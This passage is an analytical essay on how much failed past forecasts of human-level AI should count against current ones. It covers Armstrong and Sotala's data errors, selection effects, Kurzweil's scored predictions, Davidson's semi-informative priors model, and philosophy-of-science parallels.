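Armstrong and Sotala claimed that experts' forecasts looked like non-experts'. AI Impacts noticed that the pair's published data did not classify people as experts or non-experts. One of the columns describing how each person had arrived at the forecast was headed "expert authority". That column marked 62 forecasts and left 33 unmarked, the same numbers that Armstrong and Sotala had attributed to experts and non-experts respectively.

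They had apparently misread the column. "Expert authority" seems to have meant that an expert had given a date without arguing for it, or that a non-expert had relied on expert opinion. An AI researcher who gave reasons for a date was therefore counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who repeated what researchers had said was counted as an expert. Sotala thought this must be what had happened, and he and Armstrong agreed that the finding was an error.

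Some of the classifications were absurd. I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups, because they had given reasons on some occasions and not on others. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter was among the non-experts, while Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist whose quotation Minsky disowned, was among the experts.

AI Impacts thought that only about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group, although it had other doubts about roughly thirty more. The labels therefore matched real expertise fairly well, but not well enough for us to learn much about experts from the comparison. The 2014 paper had repeated the claim and given standard deviations of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, so those figures should be set aside too.

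AI Impacts had sorted the forecasters into four groups by their apparent field of work, and Armstrong used these groups to recount the horizons. "AGI researchers" here means people who work on general intelligence rather than other areas of AI.

| Group | Horizon of 10 to 25 years | Horizon over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
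| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers' predictions resemble those of futurists, while other AI researchers are noticeably more cautious. People who already believe that human-level AI is near have more reason to work on it, so this difference does not show that AGI researchers know something the others don't.

The samples are also tiny, and Armstrong himself called the data "incredibly sparse". The percentages are consistent with groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 forecasts. If those are the right sizes, the 13% for "others" is a single forecast, and the difference between the two groups of researchers is seven forecasts out of 13 against six out of 22.

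Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still clearly favoured horizons of 10 to 25 years. But the forecasts are less tightly clustered than in the original study, where 34 of the 95 (36%) fell within a ten-year range. In the new count, it takes a range of about fifteen years to include the same share.

### A cleaner set of forecasts

AI Impacts also cleaned the data by removing surveys, duplicates, entries that were not about general AI, and repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years. It added a few forecasts the original search had missed and ended up with 65. The median of Armstrong's dates was 2030 both before and after these changes.

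Forecasts made before 2000 and those made from 2000 onwards put human-level AI a similar number of years away. The share of forecasters who expected it within a given number of years differed between the two groups by at most about 15 percentage points, a difference that could easily arise by chance. This similarity is only weak evidence that forecasters say the same thing in every period. It is not very surprising, because most of the 65 forecasts date from within about twenty years of one another.

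The six earliest forecasts, all from before 1980, had horizons shorter than 30 years, the median for the whole set. If each had been equally likely to fall on either side of the median, the chance of all six falling below it would have been one in 64. The pioneers were probably more optimistic than later forecasters. This matters for the sceptical argument because many of the failures it cites are theirs.

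AI Impacts also compared people who had volunteered a forecast in public with similar people who had answered a survey. The survey dates were later in about half of the comparisons and roughly the same in the rest. Overall, public statements gave dates about a decade earlier, probably because people with something exciting to say are more inclined to publish it. A collection of published forecasts will therefore make a field look more optimistic than it is.

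Muehlhauser's study of past forecasts used this cleaned set, and he had a more basic objection to it. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts came from just three groups:

- the earliest AI scientists;
- a close-knit circle of futurists who met on internet mailing lists in the 1990s;
- people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

The searchers worked for MIRI, which one of those futurists had co-founded. MIRI had also created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. Muehlhauser suspected that the searchers had found the forecasts easiest for them to find, and that people with contacts in, say, machine learning might have found quite a different set. He advised against drawing strong conclusions from any pattern in the data, which includes the reassuring patterns as well as the embarrassing ones.

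### Why expired forecasts are a skewed sample

Even a complete collection of forecasts would have a problem, because only those with early enough dates can have expired by the time someone checks them. Three hypothetical forecasts, checked in 2012, illustrate this.

| Year of forecast | Horizon | Date named | Status in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 20 years | 1990 | Expired |
| 1970 | 50 years | 2020 | Still open |
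| 2005 | 20 years | 2025 | Still open |

A forecast can be listed as a failure only after its date has passed. This excludes cautious forecasts with distant dates and recent forecasts that are as bold as the older ones but haven't expired. Expired forecasts are therefore mostly old ones with short horizons.

All 15 were also bound to be failures, because nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so every forecast whose date had passed was wrong. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, someone who predicted in 1970 that it would take sixty years will have been exactly right, but in 2012 only forecasts whose dates had passed could be judged. The 15 failures show that some forecasters expected human-level AI much too soon, but not how often AI forecasters in general are wrong.

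The 15 expired forecasts resemble the full set of 95 partly because they are included in it. More importantly, two forecasts with the same horizon can be very different claims. "In twenty years" meant 1985 when said in 1965 and 2032 when said in 2012, and the second date can be right even if the first was wrong. If people say "in twenty years" in every decade, the people saying it in one of those decades may eventually be right.

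The resemblance does support a more modest suspicion, which Armstrong and Sotala also raised. If people predict that human-level AI is about the same number of years away whatever the state of the field, they may be relying on habit rather than evidence. That would be a reason to give their dates little weight, but not to expect human-level AI later than they predict.

### Scoring Ray Kurzweil

Shorter-term predictions allow a fairer test, because both successes and failures can already be observed. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions about the technology of 2009. For their 2014 paper, Armstrong and colleagues divided these into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them in a random order, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. Each volunteer judged at least ten statements and one judged all 172, for a total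 of 531 judgements.

| Verdict | Share of judgements |
|---|---|
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
| Weakly false | 14% |
| False | 32% |
| Could not be classified | 11% |

Forty-two per cent of the judgements were favourable. Whether this is a good result depends on how obvious the predictions were in 1999, which is hard to judge in hindsight. Armstrong and colleagues thought it impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific, and some failed for that reason. A second group of volunteers, recruited through a website, was harsher and judged 57% of the statements false or weakly false. The researchers trusted this result less because they had not randomised or blinded the exercise.

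Kurzweil rated his own record far more generously. He counted 102 of 108 predictions correct in one review and 127 of 147 in another. He had feedback available after ten years, which is more than most forecasters of human-level AI ever get, but he seems to have used it poorly. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his model, which extends the exponential growth of computing, deserves more weight than his personal judgement.

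The volunteers' judgments are useful evidence against the idea that people who make bold predictions about AI are always wrong. They are much weaker evidence about Kurzweil's best-known forecast, that a computer will pass the Turing test (by conversing as a person would) by 2029. Most of the statements the volunteers judged were about ordinary technology, and someone can foresee the spread of portable computers without knowing how hard it is to build a mind.

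### Which findings stand

The forecasts still differ so widely that many of the forecasters must be badly wrong. The evidence against the Maes-Garreau law also holds, since two different tests agree. The argument about feedback never depended on the spreadsheet, and it remains the best reason in the two papers for distrusting a date based only on an expert's intuition.

The claim that experts forecast no differently from non-experts is unsupported, because Armstrong and Sotala did not compare the two groups. This does not show that experts are better, since nobody can yet tell whose dates were closer. Forecasters in this collection did favor dates about twenty years away, but Muehlhauser's objection makes it unsafe to assume that AI researchers in general do.

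## How much past failure should count against present forecasts

Any forecast whose date passes before human-level AI exists is wrong, so the 15 expired forecasts in Armstrong and Sotala's collection all had to fail. An unbroken run of failures is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems.

Whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or 2130, every forecast that named a date before 2026 is wrong. Evidence favours one possibility over another only if it is more likely under the first, and these failures are certain under both. The missed dates are therefore no reason to prefer 2130 to 2030.

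Failed forecasts count against the people who made them. A careful forecaster in 1965 would rarely have been confident that human-level AI would arrive by 1985, so those who were confident probably had a poor method, and anyone who uses the same method today deserves the same distrust. But distrusting a forecaster only returns you to your prior, the probability you gave before hearing the forecast. Suppose you thought there was a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035, and an expert's confidence raised this to 40%. Losing faith in the expert takes you back to 10%, not down to 1%. To go lower, you would need some reason to treat an expert's confidence as evidence against early arrival.

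### Lewis's reply to Laudan

In 2001 the philosopher Peter Lewis argued that the pessimistic meta-induction commits the base-rate fallacy, which is the mistake of judging a test by its results without considering how common the condition is. If a disease is very rare, most people who test positive are healthy, even when the test is good.

Invented numbers show how this works for theories. Suppose every true theory succeeds and only 5% of false ones do, so that success is a good sign of truth. Suppose also that in some past period only 20 theories in every 1,000 were true. Then 20 true theories and 49 false ones would succeed, and a historian would find that 71% of the successful theories were false. If 500 in 1,000 are true today, then at the same success rates 500 true theories and 25 false ones succeed, and 95% of the successful theories are true.

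A long list of successful false theories is therefore compatible with success being a reliable sign of truth. To show that success is an unreliable sign, Laudan would also have had to count the false theories that failed, and he did not. But Lewis's reply doesn't show that most theories today are true. A realist still needs a separate reason to think that true theories have become more common.

Forecasts of human-level AI are an extreme case of the same problem, because until it arrives, every predicted arrival date that has passed will have been wrong, however skilled the forecaster. Like the realist, someone who thinks human-level AI is now close needs a separate reason for thinking so.

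### What 64 years without success can show

People have been trying to build human-level AI since 1956 without success. Apart from the missed forecasts, that long failure suggests that human-level AI is hard to build. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated how strong this evidence is.

Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and afterwards heard only how much effort was going into AI and that human-level AI did not exist yet. He deliberately left out everything AI systems could do, so his results are of historical interest as forecasts, but the arithmetic is still useful.

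The simplest version of the model treats each year as one attempt, with the same unknown chance of success every time. Let *f* be the chance you would have given to success in the first year, and *n* the number of years that have since failed. The chance of success in the next year is then

1 / (1/*f* + *n*).

If *f* is 1/300, it is as if you had begun with 300 imaginary attempts, one of which succeeded. Each failed year then adds one attempt to the total, so after 64 failed years (1957 to 2020) the chance of success in the next year is 1/364.

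To cover several years, one multiplies together the chances of failing in each of them. Nearly everything cancels, and the chance of at least one success in the next *m* years comes to

*m* / (1/*f* + *n* + *m* − 1).

Davidson was interested in the 16 years up to the end of 2036. With *f* at 1/300, the chance of success in 16 years is 16/315, or 5.1%, before any failures, and 16/379, or 4.2%, after 64 failures. The table repeats the calculation for other values of *f*.

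| First-year chance | Chance of success in the first 16 years | Chance in the next 16, after 64 failed years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The top row is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which he used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule assumes that success and failure are equally likely at the first attempt. Applied to AI, it gives a 91% chance of success within ten years of the Dartmouth workshop if each year counts as an attempt, and 99% if each month does. Anyone who believed this in 1956 should have changed their mind drastically by 2020.

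Someone who began with a 1/300 chance of success in the first year had little reason to revise that estimate after 64 years of failure, because it already implied an even chance that the work would take 299 years or more. The same failures count heavily against a more optimistic starting estimate. Davidson concluded that anyone who put the chance of human-level AI by 2036 much below 5% must have been relying mainly on a belief that it was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

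Failure can even make a particular date more likely. With *f* at 1/300, a person in 1956 would have given a 3.5% chance to human-level AI first arriving between 2021 and 2036, since it might have arrived sooner. By the end of 2020, the chance for that period had risen to 4.2%, because the earlier years had been ruled out and their probability had shifted to later ones. The odds of arrival in 2030 relative to 2130 did not change.

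The sceptic's case is stronger if it allows that human-level AI may be impossible. Davidson tried starting with a 20% chance of impossibility as of 1956. If *f* was 1/10, the 64 failures raise that chance to 67% and cut the chance of success by 2036 from 18% to 5.9%. If *f* was 1/300, they raise the chance of impossibility only to 23%, so here too failure changes forecasts most for people who had expected quick success.

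A sceptic might also start counting earlier, since people have tried to save themselves work for thousands of years. If every year since 5000 BC counts as an equal attempt, the chance for 2036 falls to about 0.2%. Davidson thought this absurd because technology advanced so slowly in ancient times. When he weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years. With *f* at 1/300, the chance was then about 3%.

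### Is the first-year chance arbitrary?

The result now depends on *f*, which nobody can measure, so Davidson looked for comparable cases. He listed 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build, which took a median of 75 years. He also considered how rarely a new technology transforms work and society, and a study of notable mathematical conjectures in which an open conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. He called all these arguments weak and settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for *f*.

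With a range that wide, the answer could be anywhere from 1.5% to 8.9%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary of the model, rightly stresses that choosing different comparisons would greatly change the conclusions.

In an online discussion of Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021), the forecaster Nuño Sempere suspected that hindsight had led Davidson to count the same failures twice. Davidson chose a low *f* because human-level AI is a highly ambitious goal, then lowered the chance again for the 64 failed years. But the Dartmouth proposal was very optimistic, so perhaps we know the goal is so ambitious only because of those years.

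Davidson answered that the goal would have looked highly ambitious in 1956 too, since it meant automating nearly all labour. He also struggled to think of comparable cases that would support a first-year chance above 1/50. But he admitted that knowing about the failures might have influenced his range, in which case it was too conservative. This is a weakness in the model, but it doesn't support doubts about early dates, because correcting for hindsight would mean raising *f*. At *f* = 1/50, the chance for 2036 is 12% instead of 4.2%.

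The assumption of a constant yearly chance is also unrealistic. Nobody could have built human-level AI in 1957, because too much else had to come first. Davidson tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In these models, the yearly chance starts very low, rises to a peak and slowly declines. When he kept the overall chance for the first century the same, the yearly chance after about fifty years was within a factor of two of the simple model's.

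The agreement is limited because these models assume nothing about how many steps remain. They are consistent with the last step already being under way. Davidson showed how much this matters with a variant in which success requires several independent breakthroughs. Even if each had started with Laplace's generous first-year chance of 1/2, the chance of success by 2036 would be only 0.8% if three were still missing after 64 years. A sceptic can therefore justify a very low probability, but only with an argument about what the technology still lacks, which a list of failed forecasts doesn't provide.

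### Do old failures count as much as recent ones?

Ludwig Fahrbach, a philosopher of science, argued in 2011 that Laudan's examples come from a small, early part of science and are a poor guide to the rest. The amount of scientific work has grown exponentially, doubling every 15 to 20 years, so scientists have done most of it since 1950. Nearly all the abandoned theories Laudan cited are older than that, and Fahrbach thought the best theories of the recent period had been very stable.

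K. Brad Wray objected in 2013 that scientists at earlier times could have made Fahrbach's argument from growth too, because most of anything that grows exponentially is always recent. This is a good objection to relying on growth alone, so Fahrbach's argument has to depend heavily on the stability of recent theories.

Davidson did something similar when he counted research effort instead of years. In one version, an attempt is a 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI. Judging by published papers, the number of AI researchers seemed to be growing by about 11% a year, whereas American research as a whole had grown by 4.3% a year. Each year would therefore contain more attempts than in a typical field, and his central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8%.

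In another version, each 1% increase in the most computing power used to develop an AI system counts as an attempt, and the estimate rises to 15%. That figure depends partly on guesses about spending. Davidson's cautious guess was that the most expensive training run would cost $100 million by 2036. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than that.

These versions discount old failures less than Fahrbach does because they count percentage increases, so a doubling in the 1960s weighs as much as a doubling today. Davidson also tested a version that counts each researcher's year of work as one attempt. Starting from Laplace's 1/2, it gave a 71% probability of AGI by 2036, compared with 20% when he counted calendar years. He rejected it because it would give the same probability of success in the next year even after a thousand years of growing but fruitless effort.

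A better reason to discount old failures is that they may have had a cause that no longer applies. Davidson estimated that computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable in about 2000. If human-level AI needs that much, the failures before then are almost no evidence about the chance of success afterwards. This is a version of Turing's point about small storage capacities. Whether computing power was the main obstacle is a technical question, and people who think important ideas are still missing will give the older failures more weight.

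### Would a random sample help?

Moti Mizrahi complained in 2013 that Laudan's examples were not a random sample. Philosophers had picked them because they were false, so the share of false theories among them says nothing about the share among successful theories in general. When Mizrahi later drew theories at random from reference works, he found that scientists had abandoned only a minority. (Reference works probably favour theories that survived, so this is not decisive either.)

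People who cite failed AI forecasts choose their examples in much the same way. They constantly mention Simon and Minsky but hardly ever the 42% of experts in Michie's survey who expected to wait more than fifty years. A random sample of all forecasts would correct this bias.

Random sampling might show how often old scientific theories last, because a theory from 1900 can turn out either true or false. But a random sample of AI arrival forecasts whose dates have passed would contain only failures, so only shorter-term questions can show whether forecasters have any skill.

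### "This time is different"

Davidson left out the current abilities of AI systems and how fast they are improving, which many people regard as the best evidence. He accepted that someone confident in such evidence should rely less on his model. People who defend early dates usually are confident in it, and they say their forecasts differ from Simon's in two ways.

One difference is that present forecasters can extrapolate measured trends. In 2025, the research group METR timed how long various software tasks take skilled people, and estimated the length of task that AI could complete half the time. This length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Simon had no comparable measurements. The other difference is quick feedback. Forecasters who predict next year's test scores soon find out whether they were right. Good judgement depends on such feedback, and Armstrong and Sotala found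 that forecasts of AI's arrival lacked it.

Very few people forecast when human-level AI would arrive between 1971 and 1992, so sceptics exaggerate when they answer that every generation has said its forecasts were different. But Moravec supports their point. He too relied on a measured trend, in computing power, and it continued, but his forecast failed because he also assumed that fast enough computers would bring human-level AI. Trends in task performance are closer to what is being forecast, but forecasters who use them still have to assume that the measured tasks represent the rest of what people do.

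That assumption is open to doubt, because performance is easiest to measure on tasks with checkable results. A computer can check a proof, but judging whether a system has managed a company well is much harder and may take years. If AI is weaker at such open-ended work, the trends and the quick feedback both come mainly from the kind of work it does best.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, offer a different reason for caution. They call advanced AI transformative, but argue that how fast it transforms society will be limited more by the speed of human and organisational change than by progress in its capabilities. This claim is about AI's effects, so someone could accept it and still expect human-level AI very soon.

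Every generation of forecasters has said "this time is different," but we can't tell from that history, any more than from the missed dates, which generation will be the last to say it. The phrase alone is no reason to believe a forecast, though a specific difference might be. For work that a computer or an examiner can check, the difference since the 1960s is large and well measured, so old failures should count for little. Human-level AI also has to do virtually everything else, and there the old reasons for distrusting forecasters still largely apply.

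### The same induction against warnings

People also use this kind of induction against warnings that AI is dangerous. They argue that the disasters once predicted from overpopulation and global cooling did not happen, so the warnings about AI are probably wrong too. One version that circulated in 2024 used the example of coffee, which rulers once feared but which turned out to be safe.

False alarms are easy to find, but so are dangers that people worried about too little, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the tensions that led to the First World War. To draw a conclusion about AI from past false alarms, one would have to show that they are more common than neglected dangers among cases that resemble AI. Nobody seems to have counted, and it is hard to see how one would decide which cases to include.

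A single false alarm adds almost no evidence, because everyone already knew that some warnings had been false. Mizrahi's complaint also applies, since anyone who goes looking for a false alarm will find one. The same is true when people who think AI is dangerous cite experts who wrongly declared something impossible. One such expert was the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed getting useful energy from atoms the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The coffee example isn't clearly a false alarm, since rulers feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and revolutionaries did organise in them.

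Warnings are also harder to score than arrival forecasts, because a warning can prevent the harm it describes. Scientists warned in the 1970s that certain industrial gases would damage the ozone layer, and governments later restricted the gases. If the worst damage never comes, that doesn't count against the scientists.

The selection effect is even stronger for warnings of human extinction. As Sempere noted in the discussion of Davidson's report, we could not have observed an early and highly dangerous AI. If such a system had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record that the warning was right. People can therefore only look back on extinction warnings that have not come true, whether or not the danger was real.
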